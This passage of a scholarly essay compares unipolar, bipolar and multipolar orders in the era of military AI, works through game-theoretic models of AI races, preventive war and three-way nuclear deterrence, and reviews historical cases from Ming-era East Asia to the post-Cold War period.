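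Waltz (1990), in *Nuclear myths and political realities*, called nuclear weapons a tremendous force for peace. A state with a secure second-strike capability does not need to match its rival's army or economy, so its rank among the powers matters less. However, Kargil showed that two nuclear powers can still fight a limited war, and the argument does not apply to states without nuclear weapons. Waltz and colleagues say their conclusion would change if one power gained a foolproof offensive capability, but they think technology spreads too quickly for this to happen soon.

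### Predictions for the three orders

Applied to military AI, the theories give different answers about who races, who copies and who attacks.

| Theory | American-led order | Chinese-led order | Several great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided attention and varied ties | One state's dominance is itself a failure of the system | The same | Races are milder, as each power watches several rivals |
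| Miscalculation | China races until it balances the United States | The United States and China's neighbours race to catch up | Two powers copy each other and overreact; more powers misjudge one another |
| Hopeless resistance | Others buy or imitate American AI | Others do the same if China leads in nearly everything | Powers race for leadership |
| Resisting minor powers | Minor powers arm asymmetrically, and Washington may strike them | The same, with Beijing as the possible attacker | Minor powers find protectors, whose rivalry can widen local wars |
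| Power transition | China races; either side may strike as it catches up | Safest when China is far ahead and others accept its rules | Danger rises whenever one power overtakes another |
| Secure nuclear weapons | China can resist without matching American AI | The United States can resist without matching Chinese AI | Major war is unlikely between powers with secure forces |

The theories disagree most sharply about how China would behave under American dominance. Wohlforth's argument implies that China would accept that dominance, while Waltz's implies that it would build up its strength. China's new missile silos and military AI programme are closer to what Waltz expected. Wohlforth could answer that the American lead was no longer large enough for his theory to apply, but his theory would be hard to disprove if it applied only when no country resisted.

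### Leads that are hard to see

Wohlforth's argument that a clear leader prevents wars of miscalculation depends on states knowing who would win. As Kreps noted, governments can count missile silos but cannot easily see a rival's progress in AI. Rendall and colleagues add that tests of what AI can do are imprecise and often misleading. An adversary may not know how far behind it is, or may discover only during a war that hackers have already disabled its networks. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win.

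If a rival can close the gap within a year through espionage or imitation, it has little reason to accept permanent second place. It can give way in a crisis and keep working to catch up. The leader knows this, so it has a reason to use its advantage early.

These objections are strongest against a state that leads only in AI. Wohlforth claimed in 1999 that no country would match the United States in any of the underlying elements of power for decades. An American-led order that still had the strongest navy, many rich allies and bases around the world would keep much of its deterrent effect even if nobody could rank the AI models. A Chinese-led order built mainly on AI would not, because the United States would keep most of its other strengths and could reasonably expect to catch up in AI.

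### Companies that hold the technology

Waltz wrote about states that own their weapons and decide how to use them, which poorly describes American AI. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) puts private investment in American AI at almost $300 billion in 2025, while federal AI contracts came to a little over $7 billion in 2026. In China, state-backed bodies finance and build much more of the country's AI. Şahin therefore contrasts an American network of companies, universities and agencies with a centrally directed Chinese model.

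Private development of AI makes it harder for two governments to judge each other's military capabilities. Beijing may not know what an American company has built but not released, and Washington may not know much more. The Pentagon still has to buy and adapt what companies build, so Chinese planners could overestimate American military AI if they judge it by the companies' technology, or underestimate it if they rely on Pentagon contracts.

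He and colleagues think AI might eventually give corporations, other private groups and wealthy individuals a larger role in governing the world, which would undermine the idea of counting great powers. But a company has no territory, army or nuclear weapons, and it needs government permission to export. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, much as Waltz's superpowers restrained their allies. Waltz's argument about control therefore holds up better than his argument about miscalculation, at least while governments are willing to use their authority.

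### Whether the leader is a democracy

Wohlforth and Waltz explain peace by the distribution of power, so the leading state's form of government hardly matters in their theories. Liberal theorists disagree. G. John Ikenberry attributes the peace of the American-led order to institutions that restrain the United States and that many other states accept. Monteiro replies that these institutions date from the early Cold War, so having a single great power cannot have produced them. If Ikenberry is right, a Chinese-led order would not necessarily be as peaceful just because it also had a single great power.

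The American record does not fit well with a simpler liberal argument, that democracies settle disputes more easily and fight only short wars they can win. Monteiro finds it puzzling that the United States, a democracy leading a world full of democracies, spent so many years at war. He also suggests that recent wars may have killed fewer people partly because the United States chose a heavily equipped force designed to keep casualties low. Autonomous weapons would reduce the need to put soldiers at risk even further. Voters have less reason to oppose a war if their children aren't dying in it, so AI could weaken one of the restraints that are supposed to make democracies peaceful.

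A leading power's democracy probably matters most to its allies. Japan can lobby Congress, read American budgets and take part in joint planning, which makes American superiority in AI easier to accept. This does little to reassure Beijing, especially when prominent Americans want to use AI to weaken autocracies from within. Allies would also be less reassured if the leading power kept its most powerful systems secret or let a handful of officials control them.

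### How many great powers there are now

Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) argue in *The Myth of Multipolarity* that the world is still unipolar. They concede that the United States has become less dominant over 20 years but still place it "safely above China and far, far above every other country". A critic in *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), a *Foreign Affairs* exchange, agrees that the United States can balance any single country more easily than that country can balance the United States. But he argues that the existence of balancing, whatever its intensity, reveals the distribution of power. Washington is working hard to hold China back, which it would not need to do in a truly unipolar world. He also doubts that the American lead in technology would decide a war.

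Lind, who counts two great powers, judges polarity by whether China has passed a historical threshold for great-power status, while Brooks and Wohlforth judge it by how far ahead the United States is. They could therefore agree on every figure and still disagree about polarity. Wohlforth's theory of peace also requires the gap to be so wide that resisting the United States looks hopeless, but China is resisting.

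Others reject both counts. *The Transition of International Order*, a survey of the debate, cites Stephen Walt for the view that American dominance is fading but rivalry is too mild to force other countries into camps. The survey also gives reasons to doubt that the world is becoming bipolar, including China's lack of a network of dependent allies. In Wayman's terms, this objection concerns alliances and leaves open whether China is a great power. The world could have two great powers without two blocs. By his reasoning, that is the safest combination because wars would be both smaller and less frequent.

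AI may be pushing countries into blocs. Şahin uses the term "algorithmic bipolarity" for a world in which data, computing power and new algorithms are concentrated around the United States and China. Technical standards, hardware and the need to operate with allied forces draw other countries towards one or the other. Al Majalla reports that governments used to mix American and Chinese components, but that both powers are now making this harder.

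The European Union, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia and others are investing in their own AI in response. Al Majalla points out that British and French nuclear weapons did not end the two-power Cold War, and these investments may not create a third AI power either. By Wayman's reasoning, the investments could still make war less likely if they leave enough countries free to deal with both sides and mediate between them.

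## Mathematical models of races, preventive attack and three-way deterrence

Theories about great powers rarely specify how large a lead must be, or how costly a war, before governments change their behaviour. Mathematical models calculate these thresholds by describing each government with a few numbers and assuming that it picks the option with the best average result. Most look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no side can gain by changing only its own. If the algebra is right, anyone who disputes a model's conclusions has to dispute its assumptions.

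### Racing at the expense of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

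A working AI is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − e to every other team, where e is enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to all teams. A team does not mind who wins when e = 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level:

s = μ / (e × n), or 1 if the result is higher

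At this point, reducing safety stops benefiting a team. A small cut in safety, of size d, raises the team's chance of winning by d/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won without the cut, the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The two effects cancel when s × e / μ equals 1/n.

If teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the formulas are longer. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is:

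| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race is more dangerous when there are more teams or when teams know more about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and if all capabilities are public, the leader gambles whenever the runner-up is close. Less enmity (e) lowers the risk, and halving it cuts the risk from 67 to 44 percent among five teams that know only their own capabilities.

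More competitors can sometimes make the race safer. When skill matters far more than risk-taking (μ = 6, with e at 0.5), the risk among teams that know only their own capabilities falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

Taken at face value, the model implies that a world with one AI power is safer than a world with two, and that two are safer than five. But n is the number of developers, not countries, so an American-led order with several competing AI companies could be as dangerous as a multipolar one. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out luck, since the team with the highest score always wins, and they don't let teams attack or sabotage each other.

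### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. If one state's score exceeds the other's by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where exp(y) means 2.718 to the power y, and m is the race's "decisiveness". A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning if m is 1, a 65 percent chance if m is 6, and a 95 percent chance if m is 30. Higher decisiveness generally makes a race more dangerous, because each cut in safety buys a better chance of victory.

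Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. Two states that can see each other's progress compete less if they find they are far apart, but abandon caution if they find they are close. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with high enmity, openness is safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher. This qualifies Kreps's case for a more transparent race to AGI. Transparency should help if AI progress stays unpredictable and small leads give little advantage, but not if a small lead is enough to win.

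Four historical cases illustrate the model. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Sputnik was a public demonstration that showed the race was close, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear programme and set off no race. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty know that they are far behind the nuclear powers and do not try to catch up.

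These cases fit well partly because Emery-Xu and colleagues picked one for each combination of secrecy and gap, so they illustrate the model rather than test it. The basic version also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. That suits a race for superintelligence better than one for military AI, where either side's weapons could malfunction. In the version where neither state knows its own capability, safety can fall by as much as half when both states' systems contribute equally to the danger, because each state bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit.

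Narrowing the leader's advantage can make a race more or less dangerous, depending on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the laggard is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose knowledge grows over time and who can deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, the laggard avoids risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it takes the risk while it is behind, and the danger falls once it catches up. China's position today looks closer to the second case, because it is a capable rival that is somewhat behind.

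Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a government would field an autonomous weapon with a 15 percent risk of disaster but not one with a 25 percent risk. If engineers reduce the weapon's risk from 25 to 15 percent, the government fields it, and the actual risk rises from zero to 15 percent. Further improvements reduce the actual risk because the weapon is already in use.

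*The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which the laggard in a race gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, much as the nuclear powers offered civilian reactors to countries that renounced nuclear weapons. When the prize for leading is large, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

A long enough lead could also end the competition. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled rival AI systems, not states, and found that the front-runner ends up alone if

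time to prepare an attack < lag + time to prepare a defence

Suppose an attack takes 12 months to prepare and a defence takes 3. A rival 6 months behind has its defence ready after 9 months and survives, but a rival 10 months behind needs 13 months and does not. Applied to states, the formula exaggerates the front-runner's chances because it leaves out any defence the laggard already has, such as a secure nuclear force.

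### From a race to cooperation

In the models so far, the only choice is how carefully to race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also lets the United States and China cooperate or sabotage each other. Its simplest game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but each does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so they sabotage each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might produce, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the competition worse. Cooperation to stop the spread of AGI becomes possible only when he adds risks that both countries share and that build up over time, such as misuse, proliferation or AI that does not do what its makers intend.

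A companion RAND model shows how shared risk can change the game. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let each of two countries develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Any acceleration, by either country, costs both of them c in expected catastrophe. Acceleration is the better choice against a rival that holds back if

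(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the left side is 2. A country's average payoffs are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 6 | 4 − c |
| **Accelerate** | 8 − c | 6 − c |

If c is 1, a country that accelerates gets 7 instead of 6 against a cautious rival, and 5 instead of 3 against a reckless one. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 5, although they would each get 6 if both were cautious. If c is 3, accelerating against a cautious rival yields only 5, so neither country wants to be the first to accelerate.

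A higher shared risk therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If its rival accelerates, a country still gets a lower payoff from holding back (1 instead of 3), because the risk of catastrophe exists either way. On these numbers, a country should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. This is a coordination game, close to the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Inspections are therefore valuable even when both sides want restraint.

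Repetition normally helps states cooperate, since each can punish the other's cheating in later rounds. But AGI would end this game, and Abraham and colleagues show that restraint becomes harder to sustain as it approaches. Let h be the chance that AGI arrives in any one round. If the countries fix their strategies in advance, restraint holds when

h / (1 − h) × [(0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c] < the extra interim profit from holding back

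When c is 1, the bracket equals 1. If h is 10 percent, the payoff per round from careful development must be at least 0.11 higher than the payoff from accelerating alone. If h is 50 percent, the difference must be at least 1, nine times as large. Governments that expect AGI within a year or two would therefore find it harder to cooperate than governments that expect it in decades, unless they also believed that the shared risk was large.

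The model simplifies in several other ways, many of which Abraham and colleagues list. It assumes that both countries agree on the risks, gain equally from winning and move at the same time, and that exactly one of them builds AGI. It also assumes that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If the danger grew when a second country accelerated, holding back would be less futile and trust would be easier to build. The prize A combines inventing AGI with putting it to use, whereas CNAS stresses that a country could succeed at one and fail at the other.

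*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that both sides may prefer a race to a joint pause. This could happen if the chance of catastrophe is very low and winning would benefit a country more than losing would harm it. It cannot happen in the RAND model, because two cautious countries have the same chances of winning as two reckless ones, without the danger.

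Tan's *The Suicide Region* tries to explain why the United States and China are accelerating even though they acknowledge that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. Investors in a very uncertain project usually gain by waiting until they know more, but Tan treats the race as a contest in which a state that waits may find that its rival has already moved.

### Why a declining state might attack

None of these races needs to end in war. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examined why states ever fight when peacefully dividing what they are fighting over would spare both of them the losses of war. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a state growing stronger cannot bind itself to be generous later. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war even if neither side is mistaken about anything.

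A simple version has two periods. The declining state compares

fighting now = chance of winning now × (today's stake + future stake) − cost of war

with

waiting = today's stake + (chance of winning later × future stake − cost of war)

The rising state can concede at most the whole of today's stake now. Later, it only has to concede what its rival could get by fighting, which is the expression in brackets, or nothing if that expression is negative.

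Suppose today's stake is 1, the future stake is 9, and war reduces each side's payoff by 1. A state with a 50 percent chance of winning now gets 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 by fighting. If its chance will fall to 20 percent, waiting yields at most 1 + (0.2 × 9 − 1) = 1.8, so it attacks. If its chance will fall only to 45 percent, waiting yields 4.05, so it waits. The state attacks if its chance will fall below about 44 percent, so a drop of about six percentage points is enough to cause a war.

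War destroys 2 of the 10 units at stake and leaves each side with 4 on average, so both would prefer a deal that gave them 5 each. But to give the declining state 5, the rising state would have to hand over 4 units in the future, when it could get away with handing over 0.8. The declining state would still attack even if the rising state later gave up as much as it could without preferring war itself, because the declining state would then get only 3.8 in total, less than the 4 it can expect from attacking now.

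The cost of war changes the state's decision only if it exceeds 4, because attacking yields 0.5 × 10 minus that cost, while waiting keeps today's stake of 1. If nuclear retaliation raises the cost to 5, attacking yields 0, so the state waits, even though it will later be too weak to claim anything. Even a small chance of retaliation can raise the expected cost this much. If a conventional war costs 1 and nuclear retaliation would add 100, a 4 percent chance of retaliation brings the expected cost to 5.

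Mueller's chapter for Perry World House and RAND sorts the ways to avert an attack on an AI project into three groups, and each corresponds to a number in this model:

- **Protection** lowers the attacker's chance of success. At 25 percent instead of 50, attacking yields 1.5, less than the 1.8 from waiting.
- **Threats of retaliation** raise the cost of war.
- **Reassurance** makes waiting more attractive. A believable promise of more than a third of the future stake would be enough.

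Reassurance is the hardest of these, because the rising state can break its promise once it is strong. Agreements to share technology as it develops would be more convincing than a pledge to share it afterwards, since the weaker state would already have some of what it was promised.

Mueller adds that what leaders believe about AGI matters more than how close it really is. Suppose the declining state is unsure whether its rival's AI project will work. If the project fails, the state's chance of winning a war stays at 50 percent and waiting yields a payoff of 4.5. If the project succeeds, the chance falls to 20 percent. With a war cost of 1, the state attacks once it thinks the project has more than about a 19 percent chance of success, so a government could start a war over a project it expects to fail. With a war cost of 5, the state does not attack even when it is certain the project will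 succeed.

According to Katzke and Futerman, racing to superintelligence would not carry a serious risk of attack if the rival did not understand what is at stake, did not know about the project, or thought it could win the race itself. A rival is most likely to think it can win when the race is close, so a narrow American or Chinese lead might provoke less violence than a wide one.

The attack model assumes that both governments know the odds and when they will change. This is roughly true of missile deployments but not of AI progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model in which an estimate of how soon a rival will finish its weapon predicts preventive war better than the fact that the rival is arming. A state that cannot make such an estimate might attack too early or never. Emery-Xu and colleagues also doubt that a model of dividing a prize fits a race whose winner could take nearly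 all of it.

The model also has only two states. In a multipolar world, two laggards might each leave attacking to the other, which would make an attack less likely than in the model, unless they formed an alliance and shared the burden.

### Why three states cannot all have parity

Two nuclear powers can base deterrence on equal forces, but three cannot if each insists on matching the other two combined. Let U, C and R be the sizes of the American, Chinese and Russian forces. If the United States requires U ≥ C + R and China requires C ≥ U + R, adding these gives U + C ≥ U + C + 2R, which is possible only if R is zero. Both can therefore meet their requirements only if Russia has no weapons, and the same reasoning applies to any other pair.

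A race under this rule has no stopping point. Suppose each country starts with 1,550 warheads, the former New START limit. The United States builds up to 3,100 to match the other two combined. China then builds up to 4,650, and Russia to 7,750. The United States now has a quarter of its rivals' combined total, down from half at the start, and needs 12,400 warheads to match them.

In practice, China and Russia may each count only the American arsenal, as Krepinevich expects. If the United States builds 3,100 warheads to match their combined total, and each of them then builds 3,100 to match the United States, the United States needs 6,200 to match both again. The numbers still double with every round until a country accepts less than parity or runs out of money.

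Adding powers also increases the number of relationships in which something can go wrong. Deutsch and Singer counted pairs of states with the formula n(n − 1)/2, which gives 3 pairs for three states and 36 for the nine states that now have nuclear weapons. If each pair had an independent 1 percent chance of a serious crisis each year, the chance of at least one crisis would be 1 percent with two states, 3 percent with three, about 10 percent with five and about 30 percent with nine.

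Deutsch and Singer thought that the extra pairs made the world calmer. Both conclusions are possible, because the formula counts pairs without measuring how dangerous each one is. For five powers to be as safe as two, the risk within each pair would have to fall to about a tenth of its former level. Many of the 36 pairs carry almost no risk (Britain and France, for example). But crises are not independent. In Krepinevich's "Mobilization Race", a quarrel between India and Pakistan puts three other nuclear powers on alert.

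### The smallest force that deters

States can escape the parity problem by asking how much damage they need to threaten, instead of how many weapons their rivals have. A retaliatory force is large enough if

warheads × share that survive an attack × share that get through defences ≥ warheads needed on target

Suppose a government thinks that 20 nuclear explosions would deter anyone, that 10 percent of its warheads would survive a surprise attack, and that half of those would reach their targets. It needs 400 warheads. All three powers can have 400 at once, since none needs more than the others. If two rivals attacked together and only 5 percent of its warheads survived, the government would need a larger but still finite arsenal of 800.

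The survival rate matters most in this formula. If AI-assisted search reduced it to 1 percent, the same government would need 4,000 warheads, and at zero no number would be enough. Whether sensors and software could reduce it that far is a technical question, but the formula shows why a better way of finding launchers can restart an arms race even if it comes with no new warheads.

Fearon's chapter in the Perry World House and RAND volume uses North Korea to show that a small nuclear arsenal can be enough to deter much stronger countries. North Korea's population is less than half of South Korea's, 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's, and its economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. He concludes that even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed opponent. North Korea is not a perfect example, since it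 also has a defence treaty with China and could devastate Seoul with conventional missiles. But its nuclear weapons, though a small fraction of the number America has, are probably the main deterrent to an American invasion.

A minimum force does not prevent every war. Fearon compares a pre-nuclear war between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid the side with the better army. A minimum force therefore protects a country's own territory well, because its inhabitants value it most. It protects Taiwan much less reliably, because it is unclear whether Washington or Beijing would bid higher.

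The formula assumes that governments want only to retaliate. A government that also wants to destroy enemy weapons before launch must size its arsenal to the number of enemy targets, which restarts the arms race. To aim two warheads at each of 400 launchers in China and 400 in Russia, the United States would need 1,600, and both rivals would then have reason to build more launchers. The formula also assumes that the victim knows who attacked. The attacker is obvious when there are only two powers, but with three or more, a submarine-launched missile or a cyberattack on command systems could have come from any of several countries.

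A country that fired its 40 surviving warheads at Russia would have none left to deter China, so a cautious government in a multipolar world might want a second reserve. With three powers, this roughly doubles the requirement, but the total still does not depend on what the others build.

### A lead that is safer and more provocative

The race and attack models have conflicting implications about the value of a large lead. In the version of the race where everyone's capability is public, Armstrong and colleagues find that the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity (e), up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.5, the safety level is 50 percent for a lead of 0.25 and 100 percent for a lead of 0.5. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a healthy lead leaves room for caution, provided that the leader wants to avoid a disaster as much as the model assumes. In the attack model,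 however, the wider the lead, the further the rival expects its chance of winning a later war to fall, and the more it gains by attacking now.

An American-led or Chinese-led order would therefore have a lower risk of accidents from hurried AI, but a higher risk of preventive attack, than an order in which several powers had similar capabilities. Secure nuclear forces would change this comparison by making an attack too dangerous for the attacker, which would leave the leader free to use its time on safety. They would help a multipolar order much less, because its larger danger would be accidents caused by close competitors neglecting safety, which the threat of retaliation cannot deter.

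## The historical record of dominant and rival powers

Only experience can show whether governments react to a rival's widening lead as models predict, and there is little of it. The modern state system has had a single great power only once, for 15 to 35 years, depending on when one dates the end of that period. The best-studied Chinese-led order ended in 1841. Researchers at Harvard found 16 cases since the late 1400s in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and only two of them fall in the nuclear age. No case involves advanced AI. These cases can show which reactions are possible, but there are too few to show how likely each one is.

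### How rivals answered American dominance

In early 1991 an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait with six weeks of bombing and a ground war of about 100 hours. Iraq's army was one of the world's largest and was equipped much like China's, and the speed of its defeat shocked Chinese planners. In 1993 China's leadership told the armed forces to prepare for "local wars" under high-technology conditions. Three years later, the United States sent two aircraft-carrier groups during a crisis over Taiwan, and China could do little about them. By about 2010 China had the DF-21D, a ballistic missile designed to hit a moving carrier.

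The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territories against long-range missiles, which left each exposed to the other's retaliation. The United States withdrew in June 2002, citing threats from terrorists and smaller states. The next day Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. In March 2018 President Putin presented a manoeuvrable glide warhead, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and called them a response to the American withdrawal.

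At that time the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, far too few to stop a Russian force of well over a thousand warheads. Russian planners worried about later, better defences, especially if an American first strike had already destroyed most of their missiles. The withdrawal does not explain everything. Some of the new weapons grew out of Soviet projects from the 1980s, and Russia still agreed to the limits of New START in 2010.

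In November 2014 the Pentagon responded to its rivals' progress by announcing what became known as the "third offset", a search for technology that would make up for the spread of precision missiles. The first two offsets, nuclear weapons in the 1950s and guided weapons in the 1970s, had countered the Soviet Union's larger forces. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, put autonomous systems and teams of humans and machines at the centre of the new programme. Chinese officers studied it closely, and it influenced their early thinking about military AI.

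China and Russia therefore resisted a leader that was far ahead, contrary to what Wohlforth's theory implies, but they did so cheaply and slowly. China built missiles against the carriers and airbases on which American power in Asia depends, and Russia built weapons to get around missile defences, but neither tried to match the whole American arsenal. China took almost 20 years to field its response to the Gulf War, and Russia took almost 16 to unveil its response to the treaty withdrawal. China would probably have modernised its forces anyway, since its economy grew about ninefold between 1991 and 2014.

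The United States turned to autonomy late in the period. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Great Power Competition*, the post-Cold War era showed its first signs of fading in 2006–2008. Washington seems to have pursued military AI more because its lead was shrinking than because its lead was secure.

### Was American dominance peaceful?

The United States was often at war in these years. Monteiro used a standard dataset of wars between states to compare the three kinds of system from 1816 to 2011. His unit was the great-power year, meaning one great power existing for one year.

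| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two, 1946–1989 | One, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Share of them at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Average gap between such wars | 3.9 years | 14.7 years | 5.5 years |

Measuring war in great-power years explains much of why the percentages make the American period look by far the most warlike. A world with six great powers adds six great-power years every year, most of them peaceful, while a world with one adds only one. The last row avoids this by dividing the length of each period by its number of wars. By that measure, wars involving a great power broke out most often when there were several great powers, and least often during the Cold War.

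Wohlforth (2012) called Monteiro's measures "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He argued that the years after 1990 were the most peaceful since the seventeenth century by every other measure, including the number of wars, the number of people killed and the chance that any given state was at war. The United States never fought Russia or China during those years. This is more telling than the absence of war between great powers, which is true by definition when there is only one.

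According to Wohlforth, well over 90 percent of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990 came from fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan after the original governments had fallen. American forces took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003 and stayed for more than eight years. Far better technology let the United States destroy an army quickly but did not let it impose its will on the country, which is a reason for caution about the idea of a decisive advantage.

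Wohlforth was writing ten years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. If the world was still unipolar in 2022, as he and Brooks maintain, then the largest European war since 1945 is part of the record of American dominance. His theory partly allows for this, since he had written in 1999 that the leader's calming effect would be weaker between a second-tier state and a weaker one with no close ties to the leader, which describes Russia and Ukraine fairly well. Monteiro thought the whole period was too short to test such theories, including his own.

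### East Asia with China at the centre

From 1368, when the Ming dynasty took power, until the Opium War with Britain, China was by far the strongest state in East Asia. The rulers of Korea and Vietnam, and at times Japan, sent missions that acknowledged the Chinese emperor's higher rank. They received recognition and trade in return, and mostly ran their own affairs.

The political scientist David Kang argues that this order was unusually peaceful. In *The Puzzle*, the opening chapter of his book *East Asia Before the West*, he counts only two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan from 1368 to 1841. China invaded Vietnam in 1407 and had to leave about 20 years later, and Japan invaded Korea in 1592. Vietnam fought other states in only 27 of roughly 400 years, and most of its military preparations had nothing to do with the Chinese border.

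Kang, Shaw and Fu (2016) argue in *Measuring War in Early Modern East Asia, 1368-1841* that this stability came from a shared Confucian view of the world in which ranking states was normal, and that Chinese strength alone does not explain it.

Critics first cite wars on China's frontiers. Mongols captured a Ming emperor in 1449, and in the 1750s the succeeding Qing dynasty destroyed the Dzungars, a Mongol people in Central Asia. Kang acknowledged in an article for the Association for Asian Studies that there was "plenty of violence", mainly between China and the seminomadic peoples to its north and west. His claim covers only the states that shared Chinese ideas, so it cannot show that a dominant China was peaceful in general.

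Another dispute is over what counts as a war between members. The Manchus invaded Korea in 1627 and 1636, shortly before they conquered China and founded the Qing dynasty. Counting the Manchus as outsiders excludes these invasions. In 1788 the Qing sent an army into Vietnam to restore a deposed ruler, which can be classed as either a war or an intervention in a civil war. Adding all three conflicts raises the total from two to five, or about one every 95 years. That is still few by European standards, but it makes the order look less exceptional.

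Hui, in *East Asia’s Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective*, accepts that wars were infrequent but attributes this uneasy peace to deterrence. She argues that each Chinese dynasty learned from painful experience that Vietnam and Korea could resist.

The two explanations lead to different expectations for a new Chinese-led order. If Kang is right, peace depends on neighbours accepting a lower rank, and it is hard to imagine Japan, Vietnam or South Korea doing so today. If Hui is right, peace requires only that the neighbours be too hard to conquer, and cheap drones and mines could keep them so. In that case, Chinese AI good enough to defeat those defences would remove the main cause of the peace.

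Kang also told ChinaTalk that when great powers stumble, it is often for internal reasons. The Ming are a good example, since Chinese rebels took Beijing in 1644, a few weeks before the Manchus arrived. In RAND's "Authoritarian Advantage", American withdrawal also starts with domestic problems.

### How often power transitions end in war

There is more data on worlds with more than one great power, but the answer is no clearer. In Monteiro's figures, great powers spent almost the same share of their time at war whether there were two or several, but wars involving them began almost four times as often when there were several. The only two-power period was also the first with nuclear weapons, so nobody can separate the effect of having two powers from the effect of the weapons. Wayman's finding that two-power systems have smaller wars has the same problem in the twentieth century.

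The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, from a Harvard project led by Graham Allison, lists 16 rivalries in which one power was catching up with another, 12 of which ended in war. In *Strategic Assessment 2025*, from the US National Defense University (NDU), Lynch (2026) similarly puts the share of great-power transitions since 1500 that involved a major war at three-quarters, as he had in an article for NDU Press (2024). Allison's list is one of the main sources for Lynch's figure, so the two are not independent.

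With 12 wars in 16 cases, the true rate of war could plausibly lie anywhere between about 48 and 93 percent, even if the cases were a random sample. They were not, and Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, objects to unclear definitions, biased selection and the omission of other causes. Peaceful transitions are easy to overlook because nothing dramatic happened. If Allison's team had missed eight of them, the rate would fall to 50 percent.

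Longer cases are also more likely to include a war by chance. Allison's case of the Habsburgs and the Ottoman Empire includes wars from 1526 to 1699. Two neighbours with a 1 percent chance of war each year have a 78 percent chance of at least one war in 150 years, whether or not either is rising. To show that transitions are dangerous, one would need to compare them with equally long rivalries in which neither side was catching up.

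Lebow and Valentino (2009) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Lost in transition*. They find that power transitions are very rare, that most have been peaceful, and that they result from wars more often than they cause them. The Second World War, for example, left Britain exhausted and the United States as the leading power.

In Washington Monthly (2016), Richard Ned Lebow and Daniel Tompkins used a dataset of 94 wars since 1648 that involved a great or rising power, and found that none was a war of power transition. Dominant and rising states fought often, but mostly against weaker countries or great powers in decline, as when the United States attacked Spain in 1898. This does not directly refute Allison, because he counted how many transitions led to war, not how many wars came from transitions.

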